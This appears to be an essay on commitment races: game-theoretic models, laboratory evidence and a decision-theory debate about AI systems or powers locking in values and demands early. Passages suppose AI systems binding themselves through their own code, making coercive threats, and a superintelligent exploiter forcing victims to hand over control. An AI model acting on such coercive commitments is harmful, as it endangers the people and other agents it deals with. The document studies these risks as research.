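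Some of the best evidence that fairness standards cause breakdowns comes from experiments by Alvin Roth and others in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Crawford (2013) reviews them in *Behavioural Economics*. Pairs of people bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. If a pair did not agree before a deadline, neither person got anything.

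When each person knew only their own prize, almost every pair that agreed split the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, they could also apply a second standard, equal expected winnings. An 80–20 split in favor of the person with the smaller prize would give each of them $4 on average. People with the smaller prize often asked for more than half the tickets, and the average agreement was about halfway between the equal split and the 80–20 split. Between 8% and 33% of negotiations failed, depending on the conditions. Failures were most common when both people knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

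The bargainers could change their demands until the deadline, so competing standards of fairness prevented some deals even though nobody had locked them in. The bargainers also used fairness strategically. In one version, only the person with the $20 prize knew both amounts, and the other person knew this. The person with the larger prize usually kept quiet about the amounts, which left an equal split of the tickets as the only standard they could both apply. Many people with the smaller prize complained that this was unfair, but most eventually accepted it.

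The AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* have promised to refuse unfair demands and to punish them, so a clash could leave both worse off than if they had never met. Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system might find it much easier to make a devastating commitment, by altering its own code, and that people do fight such battles, especially where no authority governs them.

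### Learning agents with different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested whether separately trained AI agents would clash in this way. They imagined two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a standard. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between B and S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. An agent trained to maximize the total would choose B, while one trained to help whoever is worse off would choose S.

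The researchers trained agents on this game, a more complex one with a similar conflict, and two games with only one obvious way to cooperate. They then paired agents that had not trained together. These pairs usually cooperated in the games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the games with a conflict, pairs that had learned the same standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that had learned different standards did much worse.

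One of the training methods did not specify a standard. Agents trained with it still settled on different outcomes in different runs, and then failed to cooperate when the researchers paired them. Training had fixed how these agents would play, although nobody had chosen to commit them to anything.

In the more complex game, two agents collect coins on a grid. Collecting certain coins together produces the largest total but favors one agent. A standard that also counts inequality lets the other agent sometimes take a coin for itself. Agents trained to maximize the total treated some of these moves as cheating and punished them, even though the other agent was following an impartial standard. This is a small-scale version of the clash Kokotajlo describes.

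The agents were simple, knew each other's rewards exactly and had no way to discuss which standard to use. The experiments therefore show how a clash can arise, but not how often more capable systems would fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might learn to settle on a standard by deliberating together.

In another experiment, an agent had a set of acceptable standards and could switch when it noticed its partner using a different one. Coordination then failed only when the two agents had no standard in common. But when one agent accepted two standards and its partner accepted only one of them, they always used the partner's. The first agent's flexibility prevented a breakdown but gave its partner the leverage.

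## When do the concessions outweigh the losses?

Published models of impasse usually leave out the loss from lock-in because they assume that bargainers already know what a share is worth to them. The simple model below includes this loss. It is an unpublished illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

### A lone commitment

Two parties divide a surplus of 1, and each either commits to its values or waits. If both wait, they split the surplus evenly and use their shares as they think best after reflecting. If only one commits, its values require a share s of more than half, and the waiting party accepts the remaining 1 − s. The committed party can't redirect its share later, so the share is worth only sv to it, where v is the retained value. If both commit, the talks break down and both get 0. The table lists the party's own payoff first.

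| | Rival waits | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| Party waits | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 − s, sv |
| Party commits | sv, 1 − s | 0, 0 |

Against a rival that is certain to wait, committing is worthwhile only if sv is more than 1/2. In the opening case, where the power took 6,000 of 10,000 units, s was 0.6 and v was 0.75, so sv was 0.45. The power therefore lost by committing, even though its rival gave way. With the same v, it would have needed at least 6,667 units to break even.

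A larger demand lowers the v a party needs, from 0.83 when s is 0.6 to about 0.63 when s is 0.8 and 0.56 when s is 0.9. But s can't be more than 1, so the required v never falls below one half. If a party could have had an even split by waiting, and lock-in would destroy more than half the worth of its share, no concession can make up for the loss.

### When the rival may commit too

Now suppose the rival commits with probability p. A party that commits gets sv if the rival waits and nothing otherwise, for an average of (1 − p)sv. A party that waits gets (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − s). These are equal when

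p = (sv − 1/2)/(sv + 1/2 − s).

The party should commit if the rival's probability of committing is below this threshold, and wait if it is above.

When both parties have the same v, this formula also gives an equilibrium in which each commits with probability p and neither can gain by acting differently. Here p can describe each party's uncertainty about which faction will win the argument on the other side, so the parties don't have to choose at random. The table shows the results when a committed party demands 0.8.

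| Retained value (v) | Chance that each commits | Chance of breakdown | Each party's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 33% | 11% | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 23% | 5% | 0.43 |
| 0.625 or less | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

Both parties do better when lock-in is more harmful. In this equilibrium, committing and waiting are equally good, so a party's expected payoff equals what it would get by waiting. A party that waits avoids lock-in and gets 0.5 if its rival also waits and 0.2 if its rival commits, so v affects its payoff only through how often the rival commits. When v is lower, committing is less attractive, so each party does it less often, which raises the other's payoff.

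Two parties with no doubts about their values do worst of all, at 0.32 each, although neither would ever regret what it had locked in. Being able to lock in values with less loss, for example by predicting more accurately what reflection would conclude, would help a party whose rival was certain to wait. In this equilibrium, however, it would hurt both parties.

Larger demands also hurt both parties. If v is 1 and a committed party demands 0.6, each commits 20% of the time and expects 0.48. If it demands 0.9, each commits 80% of the time, talks break down 64% of the time, and each expects 0.18.

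When v is above 0.625, there are two more equilibria, in which one party is sure to commit and the other to wait. With v at 0.75, the committed party gets 0.6 and the waiting party gets 0.2. Talks never break down, but lock-in still wastes 0.2 of the surplus. Each party would rather be the one that commits, and the model doesn't determine which one does. If they tossed a fair coin to decide, each could expect 0.4, no more than in the equilibrium where both might commit. With v at 1, the coin would raise each party's expected payoff from 0.32 to 0.5.

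Cong and Zhou (2019), in *Inflexible Repositioning*, find a similar one-sided pattern in competition between firms. Before they know whether customers' tastes will spread out or cluster together, two firms must each decide whether to keep the ability to change their products. If one firm is rigid, the other always does best to stay flexible. If tastes are likely enough to spread out, or are uncertain enough, exactly one firm chooses rigidity. One of their examples is Polaroid, which refused to diversify beyond instant photography, a business its chairman described as "our very soul and our whole life." When Kodak entered that market in 1976, Polaroid sued it for patent infringement and eventually drove it out.

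In Cong and Zhou's model, the flexible firm can also gain from its rival's rigidity. If tastes cluster, the rigid firm stays far from most customers, and the two compete less intensely on price. When the surplus is fixed, the waiting party cannot gain this way, because everything the committed party wins comes out of the waiting party's share.

### When only one party doubts its values

Two powers are unlikely to have the same v. Suppose one is settled, meaning it treats its present values as final and sets v at 1. The other is unsettled and sets v at 0.6. As before, a committed party demands 0.8. Each power judges its payoff by its own standards. The table lists the settled power's payoff first.

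| | Unsettled power waits | Unsettled power commits |
|---|---|---|
| Settled power waits | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.48 |
| Settled power commits | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

The unsettled power does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the settled power waits, the unsettled power gets 0.5 by waiting too and 0.48 by committing. If the settled power commits, the unsettled power gets 0.2 by waiting and nothing by committing. The settled power can work this out, so it commits without fear of a clash. It gets 0.8 and the unsettled power gets 0.2.

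If both powers had a v of 0.6, both would wait and get 0.5 each. The unsettled power therefore loses 0.3 because its rival has no doubts. It might do better by hiding its own doubts, since a settled power would have to worry about breakdown if it thought its rival was equally settled.

The settled power acts on its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. It may want to be guided by reflection but wrongly expect reflection to change nothing. If its v is really 0.5, the 0.8 share it won in the negotiation is worth only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it would have had if both sides had waited.

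If the unsettled power's v is 0.75 instead of 0.6, it would commit against a rival that was sure to wait, so the outcome is no longer certain. There is again an equilibrium in which both might commit. Each power's chance of committing has to leave the other indifferent between committing and waiting, so the settled power commits 33% of the time and the unsettled power 60% of the time. It follows from the mathematics that the power with more to lose from lock-in would commit more often, but this is hard to believe as a forecast. The equilibrium in which the settled power commits and the unsettled one waits seems a better guess.

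### Changing the assumptions

The one-half threshold assumes that a party could get an even split by waiting. A weak party might expect much less. If it would get only 0.2 without committing, it gains by committing to 0.8 whenever v is above 0.25, provided the rival waits. It can also accept a higher risk that the rival commits too. If v is 0.75 and a committed rival would leave it 0.2, it gains from committing as long as the rival's chance of committing is below two-thirds, compared with one-third for a party that expects an even split. A small state may therefore have more reason than a great power to lock in crude, half-examined values.

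Waiting might also be worth more than an even split. The arborist and the baker each did better than half an orange once they had worked out what they wanted it for. If two parties would each get 0.65 by reflecting and then trading, demanding 0.8 beats waiting only if v is above 0.81. If they would each get 0.8, the demand is no better than waiting, even if lock-in causes no loss.

The calculation also assumes that doubling a share doubles its value. If a power instead cares about orders of magnitude, as in the opening case, and having no deal is worth 100 units, then 5,000 units are a gain of 1.7 orders of magnitude and 8,000 units a gain of 1.9. If lock-in reduces that gain by the fraction lost, committing to 8,000 units is worthwhile only if v is above 0.89, compared with 0.625 for a power that values every unit equally. Even if the rival gave up nearly everything, v would still have to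 be about 0.85. Leverage therefore matters less to parties that would have little use for extra resources.

Threats can move the threshold in the other direction. Suppose a party commits to inflicting a loss of 0.5 on its rival unless it receives the whole surplus and another 0.2 from what the rival already owns. The rival loses 0.2 by yielding and 0.5 by refusing, so it yields. The threatening party gets 1.2v, which is more than an even split whenever v is above 0.42. Coercion can therefore benefit a party even if lock-in destroys more than half the value of what it takes.

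If both sides make threats, a clash leaves them worse off than having no deal, so they commit less often in the equilibrium where both might commit. If v is 1, a committed party demands 0.8 and a clash costs each side 1, each commits 20% of the time instead of 60%, and its expected payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.44. But this gain depends on both sides understanding the danger and adjusting to it. If each still committed 60% of the time, each would lose 0.04 on average.

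### The fear of going second

So far each party has made a single choice, but a party can usually commit at any time. Its v may also rise as it reflects. Suppose v starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 a year, reaching 1 after 16 years. If delay had no downside, a party without a rival would reflect for all 16 years before fixing its values.

Now suppose a rival is in the same position, and each party immediately sees when the other commits. After 16 years, each would want to commit and take 0.8. Each knows this, and would rather commit slightly earlier than be left with 0.2. The same reasoning applies at any earlier date when the committed party's share is worth more than 0.2. With a demand of 0.8, that share is worth only 0.2 when v is 0.25, which is after one year. One party commits then, and each ends up with a payoff of 0.2, although each could have had 0.5 if both had waited.

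A party that trusts its rival to wait gains by committing only if v is at least 0.625, while one that expects its rival to commit at any moment needs a v of only 0.25. If v could never rise above 0.625, both parties could also wait indefinitely, because neither would gain by being the only one to commit.

*Real Options and Strategic Competition* (Boyer, Gravel and Lasserre, 2004) reviews models of firms deciding when to build or adopt a new technology, in which they either rush to invest first or tacitly agree to hold back, which is better for both of them. In one of these models, firms that already have profits to protect can sometimes hold back, but firms entering a new market always rush because they have no such profits to lose. Powers dividing resources that nobody yet controls may be more like the firms entering a new market.

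### How competition shortens waiting

A firm that can build a factory at any time can wait to learn more about demand before making an investment it can't undo. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competition removes most of the value of this option to wait, so firms invest when they expect to do little better than break even.

In Grenadier's model, firms with more competitors invest sooner because extra output lowers the market price, and each firm bears a smaller share of that loss. Fear of being pre-empted is not the cause, because the firms commit to their whole investment plans in advance and so can't react to another's early move, as *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) explains. *Preempting Preemptive Investment* (Novy-Marx, 2009) gives formulas for the effect. If 1% more output lowers the price by 0.5%, a monopolist waits until the price is double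 the break-even level, while two equal firms wait until it is a third above that level. By the same reasoning, ten firms would wait until it is about 5% above.

Fear of pre-emption matters once firms can respond to each other. Back and Paulsen (2009) pointed out in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* that any firm could then invest slightly sooner than planned and take the growth its rivals were counting on. In the equilibrium they describe, the option to wait has no value.

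Steg shows that firms can avoid this trap if they respond to each other in the right way. When two firms each invest whenever the price passes a fixed level, the only equilibrium leaves them with no profit from new investment. In other equilibria, however, an extra investment by the larger firm lowers the price at which both will invest in future. A firm that tries to get ahead then prompts its rival to invest more and faces lower prices itself, so it has less reason to rush. The rival's threat to invest more is credible because doing so is in its own interest.

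Two powers might protect their time for reflection in a similar way if each took small steps toward lock-in and could match the other's. This wouldn't work against a single, permanent commitment, because the other power could respond only to the outcome. Novy-Marx finds that investing early to shut out a rival is profitable only under narrow conditions, such as a market that never grows and equipment that never wears out. In other markets, new opportunities keep arriving and the smaller firm can compete for them. If two powers will divide a resource only once, there are no later opportunities to compete for, so the advantage of going first is more likely to last.

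### Letting an idea mature

The closest published parallel to reflecting under pressure may be a model of scientific research. In *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015), two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random time and keep it secret. A researcher who lets the idea mature produces better work, but whoever publishes first gets all the credit. For example, Charles Darwin wanted to give a full account of natural selection, but published a short sketch in 1858 after learning that Alfred Russel Wallace had reached the same idea.

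In the simplest version, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and a result that has matured for a time m is worth L(m). The researcher should publish when

L′(m)/L(m) = λ.

The left side is how fast the work is still improving, in percentage terms. The right side is the chance, per unit of time, that the rival publishes. Suppose quality grows in proportion to the time spent, but delay reduces a result's value at a rate of 10% a year. A researcher with no rivals would wait 10 years. The table shows what happens if each rival has a breakthrough at a rate of 10% a year.

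| Rivals | Time spent on the idea | Worth of the result, compared with having no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 100% |
| 1 | 5 years | 82% |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 65% |
| 4 | 2 years | 45% |

If commitments to values worked the same way, more rivals would mean less reflection and a lower v. A party would also wait longer if its values were still improving quickly. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that more capable researchers always let their ideas mature longer than their opponents do. So a party that gains little from further thought would tend to commit first, as with the settled and unsettled powers.

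In this model, researchers can wait for a while only because neither can tell whether the other is ready. If both knew that they had had the breakthrough at the same time, neither would wait. A party gains leverage only if others can see that it has committed, but Bobtcheff and colleagues' result suggests that parties may reflect longer if they can hide how close they are to committing.

### Evidence from races

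In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) ran a laboratory test of how much people rush to invest. Each of 72 students watched the value of an investment, which tended to rise but could vanish at any moment. Each student also had a private cost, between 50 and 80 points. The first person to invest received the value at that moment minus their own cost, and the others received nothing. Students played some rounds alone and others in groups of three.

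In theory, someone with a cost of 60 playing alone should wait until the value reaches 90 in one version of the experiment and 108 in the other, where waiting is more rewarding. With two rivals, the same person should wait for a value of no more than about 67 in either version. Students invested at median values of about 80 and 87 when they played alone, and 66 or 67 in groups. Those playing alone waited less than they should have in theory, but competition still made students invest much sooner.

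The difference between the two versions also disappeared when students competed in groups. Making patience more rewarding did not make them noticeably more patient. Experience didn't make them more patient either, and the profit they held out for shrank as the rounds went on. The person with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, so the opportunity usually went to the investor who could profit most from it. But Anderson and colleagues' students were competing for money. In a race to commit to values, a party may find it easy to act early simply because it has few doubts.

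The same tendency to rush appears outside laboratory experiments, among working scientists. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses evidence from structural biology, where a public database grades the quality of each submitted protein structure. Projects with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and researchers finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with being first. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. If parties treat values the same way, they will rush most when the resources at stake are largest, which is also when mistakes do the most harm.

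These comparisons probably exaggerate the pressure to commit early. In the laboratory and in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, whoever comes second gets nothing, whereas the waiting party in a negotiation keeps 1 − s and remains free to decide how to use it. Even in science, losing a race is less damaging than in the models. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work.

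Going second can even be an advantage if the later party learns from the earlier one. In *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022) find that firms that could gain by going second wait too long, each hoping that the other will go first. A power could similarly watch how its rival's fixed values worked out before settling its own. This would matter most if the rival's demand was modest, because a power left with almost nothing could do little with what it learned.

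In other respects, the comparisons make rushing look less dangerous than it is. Two firms that both invest early still have factories, but two parties that both commit early reach no agreement. The students could also see the investment's value at every moment and their earnings after each round. A party deciding when to stop reflecting must instead guess how much its values would still improve, using the same judgment that further reflection might correct.

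## Would rational rivals make such commitments, or yield to them?

In the previous section's model, a waiting party accepts whatever a committed rival leaves it. If waiting parties sometimes refused, committing would be less advantageous and fewer parties would try it. Whether a rational party would commit therefore depends on whether its rival should yield, and people who study the problem disagree about both questions.

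### Why agents that look only at consequences would race

*The Commitment Races problem* is about agents that choose every action for its expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. If the other driver in a game of Chicken throws away the steering wheel to bully such an agent, the agent still swerves, because a crash would be worse.

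An agent like this gives in to any credible threat it learns about, unless giving in would invite too many others. It also makes threats whenever it expects the other side to give in. When two of these agents meet, the one that learns of the other's commitment before making its own has to adapt, so each wants to commit before it finds out what the other has done. Since an agent can find this out just by thinking carefully about its rival, it has a reason to commit before it has thought much.

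Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a pot of money grow or to end the game and take the larger share. Both would do better if they let the pot grow for a long time, but each gains by ending the game one turn before the other would. In a commitment race, the pot corresponds to what the agents could learn about the world and each other.

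One objection is that clever agents would see the danger and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that such agents weigh the benefits of thinking longer, but the pressure to go first makes them commit sooner than they otherwise would. An AI system that would eventually be wiser than its designers might commit before it becomes wiser. Another objection is that an AI fooled by the argument for committing early would fall for every other argument for acting before it is too late, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

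Concern for reputation often protects people from commitment races. Even a child who looks only at consequences may refuse to hand over lunch money, because paying once would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks this protection fails when the stakes are high enough, and that it may be weak among AI systems, some of which would be hard to retaliate against. People also find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make the threat binding. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, but does not say that disaster is likely.

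The argument for committing early depends on the claim that a rational rival would yield. If a rational rival would not yield, a party has much less to gain by committing first.

### Refusing often enough to make a demand unprofitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has also worked on decision theory, thinks the claim is wrong. He believes commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed.

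Suppose two parties are dividing $10, an even split is fair, and one of them demands $6. Yudkowsky recommends that the other accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. If it accepts 82% of the time, the demander gets 0.82 × $6 = $4.92 on average, less than the $5 it could have had by asking for a fair share. Making the demand earlier does not help, because the probability of acceptance is the same whenever the demand arrives. In general, a party following this policy accepts a demand for d dollars, where d is more than 5, with a probability just below 5/d.

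*Ultimatum Game* sets out the idea in more detail and explains why two simpler policies fail. A party that accepted every offer would receive only bad ones. A party that rejected everything below its fair share would get nothing from a rival who honestly believed the fair share was a cent lower. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that an unfair offer may be a mistake, so the policy removes the rival's gain from making one without trying to ruin the rival.

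The table compares the policy with people's choices in an experiment that *Ultimatum Game* cites. It leaves out the small margin that keeps the demanding party just below $5.

| Demand | Policy accepts | Party following the policy expects | People accepted | Demanding party's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
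| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

The people in the experiment punished greed more severely than Yudkowsky's policy would. They rejected demands for $9 so often that making one earned only $1.80 on average, although each of them would have gained a dollar by accepting. In other experiments, people were much more willing to accept $2 when they knew that the rules prevented the other player from offering more. This suggests that people respond to the other player's choice as well as to the amount.

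The policy loses money against a rival who will not move. If the rival has irrevocably demanded $6, the talks break down about 17% of the time, and the party following the policy averages $3.33 when it could have had $4 for certain by accepting. If the demand is $9, the talks break down 44% of the time.

### Whether to refuse once the rival is bound

Under standard theories of rational choice, a party should take the $4. Causal decision theory implies that it should accept even $1, because refusing would not lead to anything better. According to *Ultimatum Game*, the same is true of evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it would be evidence for, since the party has already seen the offer.

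Yudkowsky favors logical decision theory. On this view, a party's choice of how to respond also determines what a rival would have predicted when deciding what to demand. A rival who can predict that the party will often refuse $4 has no reason to offer it. This gives the party a reason to be someone who refuses, so Yudkowsky concludes that refusing is rational.

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted the first half of this reasoning in 1984 but not the second. In his example, two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out threats, so the other has to work as a slave. The slave can win freedom by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. But then the bomber forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave ignores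 the threat, and both die. Parfit thinks it was irrational to ignore the threat, even though it had been rational to become someone who would.

Parfit and Yudkowsky can agree that a party should adopt a policy of refusal before it meets a rival. How good the policy is depends on how many rivals would respond to it. Suppose every rival would demand $6 from a party that always yields, but a fraction a of them would ask for only $5 if they knew that the party might refuse. Refusing beats yielding on average if

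5a + 3.33(1 − a) > 4,

which requires a to be more than 40%. If rivals would demand $9 from a party that always yields, refusing is better as long as more than 10% of them adapt. So the worse the demands that yielding would attract, the stronger the case for refusing. If no rival would adapt, the party should yield every time.

This reasoning does not explain why $5 is the right share to defend. A party that predictably refused anything below $9 would get $9 from a rival who looked only at consequences. If both parties reason this way, each wants to commit first. *Ultimatum Game* calls the result "precommitment warfare" and says that nobody has derived a formal solution. Yudkowsky's policy avoids the problem by starting from a standard of fairness that both parties might recognize.

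### When the rival has a different standard

The researcher Martín Soto points out that a rival can copy the policy to defend a different standard. Suppose a party considers an even split of $10 fair, but its rival thinks it deserves $6 and the party deserves $4. If the rival asks for $6, the party accepts just under 5/6 of the time, so the rival averages just under $5, slightly less than it would have got by accepting an even split. But if the party asks for $5, the rival considers this a dollar too much and accepts just under 4/5 of the time. The party then averages just under $4, slightly less than it would have got by accepting the rival's terms.

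Each policy gives the other side the same kind of reason to back down, and neither side has more reason to back down first. Until one of them does, the talks fail 17% or 20% of the time, depending on who makes the offer. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently smart agents would not each try to be one step more sophisticated than the other, and would refuse an opponent who tried it. Soto answers that refusing also hurts the party that refuses, and that nothing guarantees most superintelligent agents would share Yudkowsky's view of fair bargaining.

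DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), argues that even if everyone agreed on what is fair, fair demands and proportionate refusals would solve the problem only if almost every capable agent adopted this policy or the others adapted to those who did. DiGiovanni doubts that either would happen. A party following the policy doesn't let its rival's demands change its own, because it doesn't want the rival to exploit it, so it can't be sure that the rival will be any more accommodating.

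Making an unconditional demand also doesn't show that a rival is irrational. It may have taken a gamble that looked good at the time and then met one of the few parties that wouldn't yield. A fight leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but both may still have chosen reasonably given what they knew. The gamble is especially likely to have been reasonable if the rival sees no downside to lock-in or if a fight wouldn't matter much to it.

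DiGiovanni also doubts that very capable agents will all come to bargain in the same way. They may converge on the best method for a problem such as designing an engine, because physics determines which designs work. But in bargaining, the best method depends on whom an agent expects to face. An AI system that has mostly dealt with agents that give in easily will learn different habits from one that has mostly dealt with agents that fight back. Two systems could accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently. They may also have to bargain over something important long before either is as capable as it could be.

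Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, is for parties who honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents get 8 points each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks that 12 points each is fair, while the second thinks that it should get 13 and the first 11. They could settle for 10 points for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets one point less than it would under the other's idea of a fair deal, so neither gains by holding a standard that favors itself. Both still get more than 8, though together they lose 3 of the 24 points available.

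DiGiovanni accepts that this works if both agents agree to the procedure, but thinks one of them might not. An agent that expects its rival to back down may worry that making conflict less damaging would encourage the rival to demand more. It may therefore prefer to keep the threat of a real fight. The rival could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would otherwise have demanded, which may be hard.

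### Acting on the policy that looked best beforehand

Some decision theorists think agents could avoid these races by being updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned its situation, even when it now knows that another action would turn out better. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto explains the idea with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, whereas an ordinary agent keeps its money.

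An updateless party can refuse an unfair demand even though refusing loses money now, because a policy of refusing looked best before the demand arrived. It also doesn't have to rush to bind itself, because it can work out later what it would have wanted to commit to.

DiGiovanni thinks an updateless approach would help with one kind of mistake. If a party bound itself to the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the alternative, the approach could let it take the alternative into account later. But it would not resolve a conflict between two parties who both understand the situation and want different outcomes.

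In the version of Chicken described earlier, holding firm is the better gamble if the chance of meeting a firm rival is below 20%. Suppose each driver decides in advance not to let its choice depend on what the other does, because a rival who knew it would swerve could safely drive on. If each initially puts the chance of meeting a firm rival at 10%, both hold firm and crash. An ordinary driver would have swerved on seeing that the other had no steering wheel, but an updateless driver keeps going anyway, because it follows the policy it chose based on its initial beliefs.

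Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they can learn anything and still respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the hard part is deciding which information should affect the response. A party that adapts to its rival's commitments avoids conflict but encourages the rival to exploit it. Ignoring those commitments prevents this, at the risk of conflict. The better choice depends on what the party believes about its rivals before it has studied them, and two parties with different beliefs may make incompatible choices.

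The same difficulty arises with commitments that a party can take back. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a case in which two AI systems, neither yet able to check what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each could have added a clause dropping the demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew about the clause could trigger it by demanding more, so each may prefer to leave it out.

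Soto considers it unlikely that superintelligent agents would reliably avoid these races, even if they could solve most other problems that seem hard to people. Greater capability makes it easier for a system to beat a human at the board game Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, because agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at taking a larger share. Soto leaves open which ability would grow faster.

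### How many rivals would yield

Kokotajlo is now more hopeful than the original argument might suggest. Kokotajlo thinks that agents that deserve to be called rational will probably handle commitments well, but that the AI systems people actually build may not be like that, at least at first. If those systems do handle commitments well, an aggressive commitment becomes much less attractive. A party has a strong incentive to commit to a large demand if it expects its rivals to look only at consequences, but if it expects many of them to resist exploitation, it risks damaging fights or an alliance against it.

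How strongly those rivals resist matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a party splitting $10 can ask for $5, which everyone accepts, or demand $9. If the rivals who resist always refuse $1, the larger demand pays only if more than 56% of rivals yield. If they follow Yudkowsky's policy instead, the party averages just under $5 against them and $9 against everyone else, so the larger demand pays even if only a few rivals yield. *Ultimatum Game* similarly notes that if most people accept $3 with a probability of 70%, but more than one in 14 accept it with a probability of 90%, offering $3 pays. Refusing just often enough to make greed unprofitable therefore deters it only when almost everyone does so, which may be one reason people refuse more often than that.

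Kokotajlo expects most agents to start with some defenses against exploitation. People have inherited ideas about fairness and a tendency to resent bullies, and AI systems may learn these from them. An agent that understood commitment races would have good reason to keep such defenses. A party that never gives in cannot be exploited, since nobody gains by threatening it. But a rival that committed to a threat before learning that the party never gives in may still carry it out.

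Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, is less confident that AI systems will inherit anything useful. Dai points out that governments often negotiate with terrorists, that heroes in popular films give in to threats, and that many people obey empty threats. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better. They might be worse, because neither evolution nor history has prepared anyone for the threats that very advanced technology could make possible.

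Kokotajlo replies that human society mostly works despite these weaknesses. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. This is less reassuring for two great powers, which have no government above them. Dai adds that exploitation today has limits because exploiters need their victims alive, working and not too rebellious. A superintelligent exploiter could instead demand that its victims build an AI system loyal to it and hand over control.

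Dai also doubts that anyone has a solution even in theory. Dai has thought about the problem since 2009 and knows how Yudkowsky would act in one simple game, but not how to turn that into a general theory of rational choice. Perhaps no such theory exists, and even the best agents can only try to make good commitments quickly while limiting the damage. Kokotajlo thinks this could be true, and suggests that a wise person with time and good tools might do better than any simple rule.

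### Is the problem easy for a superintelligence?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no time pressure to commit. The post is mainly about distant AI systems that can learn about each other only by running simulations. Such a system can think for as long as it likes before committing, provided it does not look at its rival's commitment until it has finished. A rival gains nothing by committing in haste, because the system has not yet looked at the rival's commitment.

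Each system would then commit without knowing the other's demand, so their demands might still overlap. The post proposes a rule that keeps a small overlap from becoming a disaster. If each party commits to 51% of a pie, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%. Each also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own falls short of 51%. Each party's penalty increases the other's, but the losses stop when both have 47%, so an overlap of two points destroys six points of the pie.

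Larger overlaps leave both parties with much less. Under the same rule, two demands for 55% would leave each party with 35%, two demands for 60% would leave each with 20%, and two for two-thirds would leave nothing. The rule therefore helps only if the parties can guess each other's demands quite accurately. According to the post, superintelligent agents would be able to do this because they would understand each other's biases, but Soto and DiGiovanni doubt it.

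The plan also requires each party to think about bargaining without imagining its rival too accurately. A party that accidentally works out what its rival will demand has looked too soon. The post's author soon reduced the estimated chance of the plan working to 75% for this reason, and then found a more serious flaw. A party might privately decide to yield to any rival that committed itself without knowing the party would yield. This exception prevents a fight with such a rival and cannot have encouraged the rival's demand, but if parties make it, a rival that blindly commits to a huge demand gets its way, and the race to commit first begins again. The author now claims only that the rule would limit the damage from small overlaps.

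### Where the rival's values came from

Refusing a demand can deter only someone who might have chosen differently. *Ultimatum Game* illustrates this with a robot that rejects every offer below $9. If someone designed the robot to win more money, the other party should give it $9 at most 55% of the time, since otherwise everyone would build such robots. But a farmer would be foolish to refuse a field's harvest as unfair, because the field didn't choose how much grain to yield.

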